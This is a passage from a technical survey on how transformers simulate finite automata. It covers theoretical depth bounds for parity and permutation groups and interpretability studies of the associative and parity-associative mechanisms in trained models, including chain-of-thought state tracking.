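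The remaining step is to simulate groups of permutations. Groups break down into "simple" groups, somewhat as whole numbers break down into primes. If all the pieces are cyclic groups of prime order, the group is solvable, and modular counters can simulate it. A semiautomaton is solvable if all the groups in its cascade are solvable. According to Liu and colleagues, the solvable groups include the group of all rearrangements of four or fewer objects and every group with an odd number of elements.

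Their construction handles a solvable group G in at most 3 log₂|G| layers, and any solvable semiautomaton in O(|Q|² log |Q|) layers. Neither bound depends on the input length T, but the constants are large. The explicit bound in the proof is 3|Q|² log |Q| + 7|Q|, which is 124 layers for an automaton with four states. A scan would need that many layers only for inputs of more than 2¹²³ symbols. The bound on MLP width is worse, since it includes a term |Q| raised to a power of order 2^|Q|. The theorem is therefore mainly about how depth grows, and is little help in deciding which method is most efficient at practical lengths.

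### Five objects and Barrington's theorem

A5 is the smallest group that is not solvable. It consists of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps, and S5 contains it. A5 doesn't break down into smaller groups, and the order in which you apply its rearrangements matters, so no combination of modular counters reproduces it.

David Barrington proved in 1986 that multiplying out a sequence of such rearrangements is as hard as evaluating any Boolean circuit of logarithmic depth, the class NC1. His proof turns the circuit into a list of rearrangements. "False" becomes the rearrangement that changes nothing, and "true" becomes one that moves all five objects around a ring. To compute x AND y, the list applies the rearrangement for x, applies the one for y, undoes the first, and then undoes the second. If x or y is false, these steps cancel out. If both are true and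 the two rings are suitably chosen, the result again moves all five objects around a ring, so it can serve as "true" for the next gate. Each level of gates makes the list about four times longer, so logarithmic depth gives a list of polynomial length. In a solvable group, this construction stops working after a few levels because repeating "a, b, undo a, undo b" eventually produces only the rearrangement that changes nothing.

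Fixed-depth transformers stay within TC0, so Liu and colleagues conclude that, unless TC0 equals NC1, every non-solvable automaton needs more layers as inputs get longer. The scan's logarithmic depth is then about the best possible. In principle, a semiautomaton with as few as five states can need this growing depth.

### A corridor in two layers

The gridworld is solvable, but it is a known worst case for the Krohn–Rhodes method, which needs more layers as the corridor gets longer. Liu and colleagues found a solution with two attention layers for a corridor of any length.

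The first layer adds up the moves as if there were no walls, counting R as +1 and L as −1. For RRRLLRLR the running sums are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2. The last sum is 2 but the walker is on square 1, because a wall blocked the third R. To correct for this, the network only has to find when the walker was last at a wall.

To find a moment when the walker stood at a wall in a corridor of n squares, one can look back from the current position until n different sums have appeared, and note the last place in this stretch where the sum was lowest and the last place where it was highest. The walker was at a wall at the later of these two places: square 0 if the sum there was the lowest, square n − 1 if it was the highest. Away from the walls, the sum and the square change together, so n different sums can appear only if the walker crossed the whole corridor or pushed against a wall.

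In the example, the stretch runs from position 3 to position 8, with sums 3, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2. The highest sum, 3, is at position 3, and the lowest, 1, last occurs at position 7. The walker was therefore on square 0 at position 7. The sum rises by 1 at position 8, so the walker is then on square 1.

The second attention layer looks back using 2n − 1 heads. Each head finds the latest position whose sum differs from the current one by a particular amount, from −(n − 1) to n − 1. The final MLP compares these positions. Calling this two layers slightly understates the construction's complexity, because the MLP has to find the smallest of several numbers. To do that, it needs about log n internal layers, a width exponential in n, or an extra operation that takes maxima directly.

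### What training found

Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 1 to 16 layers, eight attention heads per layer and MLPs 512 units wide. The inputs were freshly drawn random sequences of 100 symbols, and the models had to output the automaton's state at every position. For each automaton and depth, they trained 20 models and reported the best one. For each of the 19 semiautomata, the best model at some depth exceeded 99 percent accuracy.

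| Automaton | Solvable | Best accuracy with 1 layer | Fewest layers for a best run above 99% | Median accuracy at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of nine squares | yes | 92.2% | 2 | 100% |
| Parity counter | yes | 77.6% | 2 | 83.0% |
| Car on four squares | yes | 45.6% | 3 | 99.7% |
| Even rearrangements of four objects (A4) | yes | 25.0% | 10 | 74.1% |
| All rearrangements of four objects (S4) | yes | 11.3% | 13 | 91.0% |
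| Even rearrangements of five objects (A5) | no | 12.5% | 7 | 77.2% |
| All rearrangements of five objects (S5) | no | 7.9% | 13 | 99.3% best, 91.2% median |

Success on A5 and S5 doesn't conflict with the lower bound, which concerns inputs of growing length. At length 100, a seven-layer scan handles any automaton, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network learned a scan or a constant-depth solution. Liu and colleagues did not try to distinguish the two. The depths also don't follow the theory closely. A4 is solvable and is contained in A5, yet it needed three more layers than A5. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger group may be easier because its labels carry more information.

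The accuracy figures are per position, and early positions are easier because few inputs come before them. If errors were independent, a model with 99 percent accuracy per position would get all 100 states in a sequence right only 37 percent of the time.

Training was also unstable. Some runs got worse after improving, and runs that differed only in their random start reached very different accuracies. For a counter modulo 4, the median accuracy was 64.3 percent with 15 layers and 99.3 percent with 16. For three parity counters running side by side, the best run reached 100 percent with ten layers but 80.6 percent with 16. Reporting the best of 20 runs is reasonable for testing whether training can find a shortcut, but it reveals little about what a typical run learns.

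There is very little evidence about what happens inside these networks, and it consists mainly of attention maps from models trained on the corridor. In a four-layer model, one first-layer head spread its attention evenly, as a head that adds up moves would. Some last-layer heads concentrated their attention on the most recent position where the walker was at a wall and gave none to earlier positions. Liu and colleagues consider these patterns consistent with their two-layer solution, but they do not claim that the networks implement the same algorithm.

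The match is fairly loose. For nine squares, their construction uses 17 heads in the second layer, and the model had eight. The heads in the construction search for particular sums, and only the final MLP works out which position was at a wall. A trained head that goes straight to the wall must be using information that earlier layers have already computed, and the maps don't show how. Attention maps also don't show what a head copies or whether later layers use it. The paper reports no patching experiments to settle this, and its authors say they could interpret only a few simple models. (Later researchers did find scans in trained models by intervening on them.)

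### Counting and its failures

The best evidence for counting comes from the networks' mistakes. A parity network that counts the 1s and then looks up whether the total is even has to learn the answer for each total separately, so it should fail on totals it rarely saw in training. The automaton doesn't have this weakness because it stores only one bit.

Liu and colleagues tested this on parity models trained on strings of 40 fair coin flips, which usually contain about 20 1s. At the same length, accuracy fell as they moved the share of 1s further from one half. If 90 percent of the symbols are 1s, a string contains 36 of them on average. Fair coin flips give 36 or more about once in 10 million strings, so even five million training strings would probably not include one. When they sorted the test strings by number of 1s, accuracy was also worse at unusual totals.

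The models did worse on unusually low totals than on unusually high ones, although both are equally rare at the end of a training string. Low totals are common near the beginning of training strings, so the models may have learned to associate them with early positions. That association would not hold in a test string with few 1s, where the total is still low near the end. Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by randomly shifting the position numbers during training, and performance on low totals improved considerably.

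Accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than the training length of 40. Randomly shifting positions by up to 400 places during training exposed the models to higher position numbers, which helped a lot but did not restore perfect accuracy. This is expected if the models count, since longer strings also produce totals that did not occur in training. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, stayed at 100 percent on all these tests, as did a transformer that wrote down each state and attended mainly to recent tokens.

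This is good evidence that the parity models relied on something like a count, but it comes only from their outputs. Nobody in this study located the count in the activations or changed it to see whether the answer changed accordingly. The result also may not carry over to the other 18 automata.

When Liu and colleagues hid most of the states from the training data, transformers got much worse at S5 but the LSTM did not, and both still did well on parity.

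### How many layers and heads parity needs

Liu and colleagues' parity counter has one layer, but its MLP gets wider as the input gets longer. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that a single layer of fixed size cannot compute parity for inputs of every length.

The proof by Kozachinskiy and colleagues uses average sensitivity, the number of input bits whose flipping would change the answer, averaged over all inputs. For parity of n bits this is n, the maximum, because flipping any bit changes the answer. In a one-layer transformer, each head outputs a ratio of two sums, and every bit adds a separate term to each sum. An MLP of fixed size can then apply only a fixed number of tests to these sums. The proof shows that the average sensitivity of the result grows no faster than √n times a power of log n. Parity exceeds this limit once n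 is large, so one layer cannot compute it. One layer can compute majority voting, whose average sensitivity is only about √n because a single vote matters only when the count is nearly tied. The limit holds even with unlimited numerical precision and position encodings that depend on the length of the input.

David Chiang and Peter Cholak showed in 2022 that two layers are enough to compute whether the number of 1s in an input is odd or even. Roughly, the first layer counts the 1s and marks the position with that number, and the second checks whether that position is odd or even. Each position needs access to the length of the whole input. Later constructions removed this requirement but added others, such as attention that selects only the top-scoring positions. Kozachinskiy and colleagues give a four-layer version with ordinary softmax attention and position encodings that don't depend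 on the input length. It also works when each position attends only to earlier ones, as in most language models.

Without an MLP, parity requires many more attention heads. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) proved in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* that a one-layer, attention-only model needs exactly k heads to compute the parity of k bits. For 100 bits it needs 100 heads, even with larger vectors or higher precision.

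The case of one head and two bits shows why. The head's output is a ratio whose denominator is always positive, so only the sign of the numerator F matters. Each bit contributes separately to F, and therefore

$$F(0,0) + F(1,1) = F(0,1) + F(1,0).$$

Parity would require the left side to be zero or positive and the right side to be negative, which is impossible. With k heads, clearing the denominators gives a sum of products of k factors, each of which depends on at most one bit. If there are k + 1 bits, every product leaves out at least one, so the total over even inputs minus the total over odd inputs is zero, and the same contradiction follows.

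For the other direction, Rajaraman and colleagues give head j the denominator c + j, where c is the number of 1s, and a numerator that is a linear function of c. Adding k such fractions gives a polynomial of degree k over a positive denominator. Such a polynomial can change sign k times, which is just enough for the sign to alternate across the counts 0 to k.

The three results are consistent because they place different limits on the model. One head is enough if the MLP can grow with the input. If everything has a fixed size, one layer fails on long inputs, and without an MLP, the number of heads has to grow with the input.

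None of this explains why parity is hard to learn at lengths where a solution exists. Liu and colleagues trained 20 one-layer models, whose median accuracy was 56.4 percent, barely better than guessing. The best reached 77.6 percent. MLP width is probably not the obstacle. The trained MLPs had 512 hidden units, fewer than the 800 their construction uses for 100 symbols, but a zigzag line through all possible counts needs only about 100. The more likely obstacle is that knowing 99 of 100 random bits gives no information about their parity, so a network that has found most of the relevant positions still does no better than chance. Labels at every position help somewhat, because the first few states are easy to learn.

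Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) point out in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* that the solution is also fragile. Their construction, too, averages the relevant bits and has an MLP compute the remainder. With 100 bits, flipping one changes the average by only 0.01 but must switch the output between 0 and 1. Such a steep function amplifies small errors in the weights. They derive an upper bound on the error on new inputs for networks that have small weights and whose training error changes little when the weights change slightly. For parity, this bound grows exponentially with the length of the string if the network answers in a single pass, but only linearly if it writes out intermediate steps.

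An upper bound that grows exponentially doesn't prove that learning will fail, since the true error could be far below it. The argument also assumes that training finds a solution with smaller weights and less sensitivity than the hand-built one. Lintilhac and Shaikh report that trained networks did better than their construction on both counts by roughly a factor of 100. That supports the assumption, but the trained networks may compute the answer in some other way.

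## Tracking a sequence of permutations

Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can simulate an automaton by composing maps in a scan, but their experiments did not show whether trained models do this. To find out, Li and colleagues examined the internals of language models they had trained to track three or five objects through a long series of rearrangements.

The model reads a sequence of permutations and after each one outputs the total rearrangement so far. The name 231 means that the object in place 1 moves to place 2, the one in place 2 to place 3, and the one in place 3 to place 1. If the input is 213, 231, 132 and the objects start as ABC, their order becomes BAC, then CBA, then CAB. The correct outputs are therefore 213, 321 and 231. With five objects, 42315 followed by 12534 turns ABCDE into DBCAE and then DBAEC, so the correct final output is 32514.

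Any permutation can be written as a series of swaps, and its parity is even or odd depending on whether the number of swaps is even or odd. With three objects, 123, 231 and 312 are even and the other three are odd. To get the parity of the current state, a model only needs to count the odd permutations it has read. In the example, two of the three inputs are odd, so the final state, 231, must be even.

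### Four algorithms and what each predicts

Li and her co-authors listed four algorithms a transformer might use and worked out what results each would produce under probing and "prefix patching". For prefix patching, they used clean and corrupted sequences that differed only in their first permutation. At one layer of the corrupted run, they replaced the residual stream at every position up to a chosen point with its clean values. If this restores the clean answer, that prefix contains all the information about the first permutation that the last position still needs. The shortest prefix that restores the answer shows how far the information has travelled by that layer.

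Suppose there are eight permutations and we want the state at position 8.

The sequential algorithm performs one transition per layer. Position 1 holds the first state from the start, layer 1 computes the second state at position 2, layer 2 computes the third at position 3, and so on. Once a position's state has been used to compute the next one, later layers don't read that position, so the patched prefix must grow by one position per layer. The number of positions where a probe can read the correct state also grows by one per layer.

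The parallel algorithm computes all the states at once, within a fixed number of layers. Before this computation, only position 1 carries the first permutation, so patching it is enough. Afterwards, position 8 already holds a state computed from that permutation, so only a patch that includes position 8 has any effect. Probes should go from reading almost no states before the computation to reading all of them after it. Such an algorithm exists for permutations of three objects, but Barrington's theorem makes one unlikely for five if it has to work at every length.

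In the associative algorithm, which is the scan, each position holds the product of the last 2ˡ permutations after layer l. The first permutation passes from position 1 to position 2, then to position 4, then to position 8. The necessary prefix therefore doubles in length with each layer, and the number of readable states also doubles.

As far as Li and colleagues knew, the parity-associative algorithm was new. It first computes the parity of every state by counting odd permutations, which takes a fixed number of layers, and then uses a scan to compute whatever else identifies the state, which they call the parity complement. Its patching pattern depends on whether changing the first permutation also changed the parity of the final state. If the parity is the same in both runs, patching only needs to restore the complement, and the pattern matches that of a scan. If the parities differ, position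 8 computes the wrong parity early, and after that only a patch of the whole sequence fully restores the answer. Patching a shorter prefix can still restore the complement, in which case the model should output a state with the clean run's complement and the corrupted run's parity. Since the clean and corrupted answers each match that state in one respect, the model should score them about equally, which gives a normalized logit difference of about one half.

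The table assumes that the parallel algorithm finishes in layer 2 and that the parity-associative algorithm computes parity in layer 1. Each cell gives the values after layers 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| Algorithm | Shortest prefix that fully restores the answer | Positions with a readable state | Positions with a readable parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Parallel | 1, 1, 8, 8 | 1, 1, 8, 8 | 1, 1, 8, 8 |
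| Associative | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| Parity-associative | 1, 2, 4, 8 if the parities match, 1, 8, 8, 8 if they differ | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1, 8, 8, 8 |

The last column holds only if a linear probe can read parity from the network's representation of a state, which is not guaranteed.

### Two mechanisms in trained models

For each task, Li and her co-authors used 90 percent of their million sequences for training and kept the rest for analysis. Their main model was Pythia-160M, pretrained on a large collection of text, which they fine-tuned for 20 passes through the data. They also trained Pythia and GPT-2 models of several sizes, some pretrained and some starting from random weights. These networks are large for the task. Pythia-160M has 12 layers and 160 million parameters, while the complete transition table for three objects has 36 entries. Most of the networks that learned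 modular addition had a single layer.

The patching results fell into two clusters, one matching the associative algorithm and the other the parity-associative algorithm. Both clusters appeared with three objects and with five. Two runs that differed only in the order of the training data could end up in different clusters. Probing and patching always gave the same classification for each model.

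In both types, the accuracy of the state probe grew roughly exponentially with depth. The parity probe succeeded from an early layer onwards in parity-associative models, but only at the last layer or not at all in associative models. At around the second layer of the parity-associative models trained on three objects, the state probe gave the right state a probability of about one third, as expected if the model represents only the parity at that point, because three states share each parity.

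Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential algorithm. This was almost guaranteed for Pythia-160M, because its 12 layers, at one transition per layer, could process only about the first 13 symbols of a 100-symbol sequence. The absence of the parallel algorithm is more informative, at least for three objects, where a constant-depth solution is theoretically possible.

The parity-associative models also had attention heads that attended almost exclusively to odd permutations, as a mechanism for counting them would need to. Li and her co-authors scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it paid significantly more attention to odd permutations than to even ones. With three objects, the two best heads in a parity-associative model scored 90 and 86 percent, and with five objects the best two scored 84 and 81 percent. No head in the associative models scored above 6 percent.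 Some of these "parity heads" covered only part of the sequence, such as one that responded to odd permutations near the middle and another that responded to those near the end.

In the last layers of parity-associative models trained on three objects, the six states formed a triangular prism, with the three even states at the corners of one triangle and the three odd states at the corners of the other. One direction in the residual stream therefore encoded parity, and the two directions perpendicular to it encoded which of three even–odd pairs the state belonged to. All the examined models of this type had such a prism, but the pairs varied between models. One possible pairing is 123 with 213, 312 with 132, and 231 with 321, where swapping the first two objects before applying an even permutation gives its odd partner.

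With five objects, parity still had its own direction, but the other two plotted directions separated the 120 states into only four clusters, according to the position of the digit 1 in the state's name, with positions 4 and 5 sharing a cluster. Except for the merged cluster, these are cosets of the kind Stander and colleagues found in networks that multiply just two permutations.

### Cutoff lengths and phases of training

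Models of both types were almost perfect up to a length close to the training length of 100, then got worse quickly. Li and colleagues defined the cutoff as the length at which accuracy falls below 98 percent. In associative models, the cutoff was the same for the state and its parity. In parity-associative models, the cutoff was longer for parity, so at some lengths the model still got the parity right but not the state. Associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than parity-associative models did.

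The difference appeared early in training. Associative models learned parities and states together, first for short sequences and then for longer ones. Parity-associative models learned the parity for all 100 positions before they began to learn the exact states. They also tended to converge more slowly and to a higher loss.

Li and her co-authors hoped that starting with short sequences would discourage the models from using parity, because counting seemed less useful there. They trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 tokens, then 25, then 50, then 100. Two became associative and three parity-associative, so the curriculum had no obvious effect. The two types had diverged by the end of the 25-token stage, when all five models were perfect at that length but only the associative ones could also handle 50.

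### What determines the mechanism

Model size had little effect on which mechanism a model learned, while architecture and starting weights mattered much more. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the associative and parity-associative mechanisms, whether or not they were pretrained. Pythia models tended to learn the associative mechanism if pretrained and the parity-associative one if not. For these comparisons, Li and colleagues classified each model by its accuracy at different sequence lengths after 10,000 training steps, without repeating the full set of probes and patches, so these proportions are less certain than the findings from the case studies.

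They could also make models parity-associative by first training them to predict only the parity of the state. This worked even on pretrained Pythia models, which would otherwise have become associative. Adding a loss term that rewarded an early layer for encoding parity had the same effect.

The opposite intervention is harder to explain. Li and her co-authors created artificial documents whose only words were the six permutations of three objects. Each document mixed four "topics", and each topic used some permutations much more often than others. Models that first learned to predict the next word in these documents always went on to learn the associative algorithm, and a second set of topics gave the same result. Training first on documents of uniformly random permutations did not change the proportion of models that learned each algorithm. The order of words in a topic model carries no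 information, so it isn't clear why this training should favour an algorithm that depends on order.

The effect of ordinary pretraining also seems to depend on how the task is worded. When the researchers expressed the three-object task in English, with instructions such as "Swap positions 2 and 3", the pretrained Pythia model showed signs of the parity route, while the one trained from scratch looked more like an ordinary scan.

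Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, help explain why models tend toward parity in particular. They prove that a model that ignores input order can recover only the properties of the product that reordering the inputs never changes. For the group of all permutations of a given number of objects, parity is the only nontrivial property of this kind. Other groups have different ones, and some have none.

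They trained small transformers, mostly with four layers and 3.16 million parameters, on sequences of 100 elements from many groups. Beyond a short initial stretch of each sequence, the models typically tracked only what can be computed without the order of the inputs. For permutations of four objects, they identified the parity more than 99.7 percent of the time but picked the right one of the 12 states with that parity only 8.3 percent of the time, which is chance. For even permutations of five objects, where the inputs don't narrow down the state at all if their order is ignored, the models performed at chance. Shuffling the earlier inputs barely changed predictions beyond the initial stretch.

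Even after five million updates, a model trained on four objects tracked exact states reliably only up to the ninth position. Four layers of pairwise composition can cover at most 16 symbols, so a small model would struggle to run the full scan anyway. These networks resemble parity-associative models whose second stage hardly works. With a different training setup, however, one model tracked, with nearly 100 percent accuracy up to position 20, a finer property of four-object permutations that depends on order, unlike parity.

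### The missing step in the parity route

Li and colleagues did not specify how the parity-associative models compose two complements. Their pseudocode uses a deliberately vague function called "comp" for this step, and they suspect that the real mechanism is brittle and perhaps partly memorized.

If a network records only which of the prism's pairs (123/213, 312/132 or 231/321) each block's product belongs to, the pairs for two blocks don't determine the pair for their combined product. For example, suppose the first block's product is 312 and the second block's pair is 123/213. If the second product is 123, the total is 312, but if it is 213, the total is 321, which belongs to a different pair.

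Zhang and Li's general result covers this case. If the summaries of any two blocks always determine the summary of their product, then the permutations with the same summary as the identity, the permutation that changes nothing, must form a "normal" subgroup. A subgroup is normal if applying any fixed permutation before each of its members gives the same set of permutations as applying it after each of them. The even permutations form a normal subgroup, which is why parities can be combined on their own. The subgroup containing only 123 and 213 is not normal. With five objects, no normal subgroup lies strictly between the even permutations and the identity, so no summary finer than parity can be combined on its own unless it identifies the full permutation.

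A network can get around this by using the parity again. From the running parities at positions 4 and 8, it can compute the parity of permutations 5 to 8. That parity and the complement together identify the block's whole product, so the network can carry out the composition. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) describes a related construction for three objects. It works like Liu and colleagues' car on a track of three squares, with the parity setting the direction of travel.

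Nobody has shown that the trained models do any of this. In Li and colleagues' pseudocode, comp receives only the two complements, although these start out as whole permutations and could carry parity information. The shorter state cutoff suggests that the second stage is the weak part, but we can't tell from it what that stage computes.

### What the signatures leave open

Li and colleagues don't treat a matching signature as proof, and they expect the real mechanism to be more complex. Prefix patching shows where information about the first permutation is, but it doesn't show whether a position holds the product of four permutations or the four separately, to be multiplied later.

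The state probes fill part of this gap. The states of longer prefixes become readable with each layer, so the model evidently composes permutations along the way, at least from the start of the sequence. But the associative algorithm also requires products of blocks in the middle. After layer 2, for example, position 8 should hold the product of permutations 5 to 8, whatever came before them. The probes tested only for running states and their parities, not for these block products.

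An interchange intervention could test whether the model runs a scan. It would replace the contents of position 8 after layer 2 with those from another sequence whose last four permutations have a different product. If the model runs a scan, its answer should be the original product of the first four permutations followed by the new product of the last four.

Other experiments by Li and colleagues do support some kind of hierarchy. When they set single positions to zero, every position mattered in the early layers, but the important positions were increasingly far apart in later layers. In the associative models, the strongest attention connections formed a tree with redundant and crossing branches, which the researchers suspect come from several overlaid trees. So there is good evidence that these models combine information in a roughly tree-shaped order. It is plausible but less certain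 that they run the textbook scan.

### Why the scan stops working on longer inputs

A perfect scan should have no sharp limit near the training length if the network can add another round. In a transformer, however, each round runs in a different layer with its own weights. Training on 100 symbols requires only seven rounds, which can cover up to 128 symbols, so it does not push the network to learn an eighth.

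Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how much transformers reuse what they learn at one sequence length to learn others. They found the fewest training examples a network needed to learn each length separately, added these numbers, and divided the sum by the number needed to learn all the lengths together. A ratio well above 1 means examples of one length help the network learn others. For addition modulo 5, six-layer transformers had ratios of about 1 or less, while recurrent networks had ratios far above 1 when trained in the formats that suited them.

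For parity with a label at every position, the transformer needed 27 training sequences when the maximum length was 5 and about 11,700 when it was 30. An LSTM needed four and two, respectively. Modular addition, including parity, doesn't require a scan, so this is only indirect evidence about Li's models, but it fits their cutoffs.

The scan itself is not the obstacle. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proves that two-layer networks need a width exponential in the sequence length to learn such products perfectly, and constructs deeper networks that compose neighbouring pairs in logarithmic depth. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) tests a transformer with a scan built into its architecture. On the five-object task, the model's error rate stayed very low on sequences much longer than those in training, unlike GPT-2's.

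Transformers do not always learn the five-object task, even at the training length. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports that transformers trained directly on the hardest class of problems, which includes this task, failed on sequences like those they had trained on. Li's success at length 100 must therefore depend partly on the choice of model and training.

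### Language models that nobody trained on permutations

Fine-tuning on a million sequences may create a mechanism that ordinary language models don't have. Li's team planned to test models without fine-tuning, according to MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios*. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has since tested pretrained models with 2 to 70 billion parameters on a related task. The models read English sentences describing objects being put into boxes, removed or moved, then complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

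Tang and colleagues found no layer-by-layer tracking. They probed the 13-billion-parameter model CodeLlama at the last token before the answer. For objects the text had mentioned, probes predicted whether an object was in the box in question with almost 90 percent accuracy, but predicted which box it was in with less than 30 percent accuracy. The model had gathered the information for this question and had not kept a record of all the boxes. If the model applied the changes one after another, the box's earlier contents should become readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but they did not.

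The models seemed to collect the relevant objects in parallel once the question was clear. They handled removals by marking the object with a tag that suppressed it everywhere, which led to predictable mistakes. Tang and colleagues suspect that the results differ from Li's because the text names each object that is moved. A model can then find the answer by looking up mentions of the object, whereas a permutation such as 231 doesn't identify the objects in the places it rearranges.

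## Writing the state down at every step

Within one pass, a transformer layer can't carry a state from symbol to symbol as an automaton does. But a language model generates one token at a time and reads everything it has already written, so a state it writes after one pass becomes an input to the next. Researchers call these written steps a scratchpad or a chain of thought. A model that writes the state after every symbol takes 100 passes to process 100 symbols, and computes one transition in each pass.

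Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, described how a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer can write down the state at every step. The model writes the states after an end marker that follows the input. For 0110, the symbols are at positions 1 to 4, the marker is at position 5, and the states 0, 1, 0, 0 go into positions 6 to 9. When the model is about to write the third state, the last token is the 1 at position 7. The first attention head fetches the end marker's position, 5. The first MLP computes 7 − 5 + 1 = 3, and the second head uses the result to fetch the symbol at position 3, which is 1. The previous state is the current token, so the residual stream already holds it. The second MLP applies the transition function to state 1 and symbol 1, and the model writes 0.

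Only the last operation depends on the automaton. Cabannes and colleagues trained a model to copy strings of bits, then retrained only its second MLP on parity, and the model reached 100 percent accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the data. In models trained on strings of up to 32 symbols, the attention maps matched the description. Blocking all attention except to the end marker and the next symbol left accuracy perfect, while blocking attention to either one reduced it to nearly chance. Some networks learned other solutions, especially those with short vectors, which make the position arithmetic difficult. One-layer transformers also learned to write correct parity states, so they must have used a different mechanism.

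### Making the network use what it writes

A network can write down every state without using them. Liu and colleagues found this when they tried to fix the parity models that failed on longer strings. They alternated symbols and states, so for the string 0110 the model's input is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 when it writes the final state. With this scratchpad alone, models trained on strings of 40 symbols did no better on longer strings than models without one. The models with a scratchpad could still count the 1s without using the states.

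Adding a recency bias, which favours attention to nearby tokens, solved the problem. Accuracy stayed perfect on strings of up to 128 symbols and when the share of 1s varied from 5 to 95 percent. The bias pushes the model towards the current symbol and the state just before it, which are all it needs. The bias would not help without the scratchpad, because the parity of a string depends equally on all its symbols. The model needs one pass per symbol, so it is slower than a shortcut solution.

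Other remedies also make the relevant tokens easier to find. The scratchpad in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) gives the index of each 1 next to the running parity, and transformers trained with it generalized well to longer strings. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) instead uses an attention mask to reduce how much text the model attends to at each step.

### Sixty states in GPT-2

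Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, examined the transition step in much larger networks. They trained GPT-2-style models to multiply sequences of elements from three groups, each with 60 elements. Z60 is addition modulo 60. A4×Z5 pairs an even rearrangement of four objects with a number modulo 5. The order of the inputs matters in this group, but it is solvable. A5, the even rearrangements of five objects, is not solvable. The model reads all the symbols and a colon, then writes the states one by one.

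They compared this model with eight others of the same depth and width, and counted a sequence as correct only if every state was right. The scratchpad transformer and the LSTM learned all three groups at the lengths tested. Ordinary transformers failed on longer sequences, as did versions with added recurrence, repeated layers or blank "pause" tokens. These models failed even on A4×Z5, for which constant-depth solutions exist.

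In another test, each training sequence used symbols from only one subset of the group, such as the rearrangements in A5 that rotate three objects, while the test sequences mixed symbols from the whole group. The scratchpad transformer generalized perfectly and the LSTM did not. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the transformer reads its written states as well as the input, though they acknowledge that the result doesn't rule out every kind of shortcut. The comparison is also not entirely fair, because the LSTM did not write out states it could read back.

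The researchers patched in activations from prompts with different answers to find the components responsible. The first MLP mattered at the position of the next symbol, and the late MLPs mattered at the last written state. Attention heads had little effect by this measure, although some carried the symbol to the last position. They then used the logit lens, which decodes a vector from inside the network as if it were the final output. The last of the 12 MLPs accounted for 72 percent of the increase in the correct state's logit.

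Of the 3,600 combinations of a previous state and a symbol, exactly 60 lead to each next state. For each neuron, Zhang and colleagues multiplied its activation on every combination by the amount its output raises the logit of the correct next state. They took the 60 combinations with the highest products and compared them with the 60 that lead to each state. If at least 12 matched (an F1 score of 0.2), they assigned the neuron to that state. They assigned 90.0 percent of the neurons in the last MLP, 79.6 percent in the one before it and 38.7 percent in the one before that. For 15.5 percent of the neurons in the last MLP, all 60 matched.

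They calculate that 60 random combinations would score only 0.017, but this baseline is too low. The products already include information about the correct next state, so a neuron that fired equally on all 3,600 combinations would score a perfect match with whichever state its output favours most. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a neuron fires selectively.

Their two other metrics avoid this problem because they depend only on which neurons are active. Let $N_p$ be the set of neurons active on prompt $p$. For two prompts that lead to the same next state,

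$$\text{Compression} = \frac{|N_p \cap N_{p'}|}{|N_p \cup N_{p'}|},$$

and for two prompts that lead to different states,

$$\text{Distinction} = 1 - \frac{|N_p \cap N_{p'}|}{|N_p \cup N_{p'}|}.$$

If one prompt activates neurons 1 to 4 and the other activates neurons 2 to 5, the prompts share three of five neurons. Compression is then 0.6 if the prompts lead to the same state, and distinction is 0.4 if they don't. A network in which every neuron always fired would have perfect compression and zero distinction, so both need to be high. For the last MLP, both averages were close to 1 at every step. The results were similar for the other two groups and for a model with 744 million parameters.

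### Is the automaton in the network or in the text?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network contains an automaton. The neurons do more than restate the text, because they represent the next state before the model writes it. In Z60, state 10 with symbol 5 and state 50 with symbol 25 both lead to state 15. High compression means the two prompts activate nearly the same neurons, even though their states and symbols differ. A lookup table with a separate neuron for every combination of state and symbol could give the same answers with a compression of zero.

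High distinction is less informative because these neurons are in the last MLP, and any network that answers correctly must separate the 60 possible answers by the time it produces its output. The metrics are evidence of a transition function that groups its results by state. An automaton also needs a memory, which here is in the text. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes studying the written reasoning of language models in general as an encoded computational state.

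The neurons also don't represent a state quite as an automaton does. Of the most active neurons in the last MLP, 79.7 percent belonged to the correct state, but those made up only 25.3 percent of the neurons assigned to that state. Zhang and colleagues suggest that different neurons are active at different steps, whereas in an automaton state 15 is the same state at the third step and the eighth. Compression and distinction don't test whether a state is represented the same way across steps, because they compare prompts within a single step.

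An untrained network makes a good baseline for claims about internal states. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on symbols from a process that moves randomly between four hidden states, then sorted the activations into four clusters and estimated the transition probabilities between them. When the symbols largely revealed the state, the error was 0.114 for trained networks and 0.120 for untrained ones, so nearly all the apparent structure came from the input. With less revealing symbols, the error was 0.221 for trained networks and 0.271 for untrained ones. In Zhang's models, random weights might likewise expose the last written state, but they are unlikely to group 3,600 combinations by their product.

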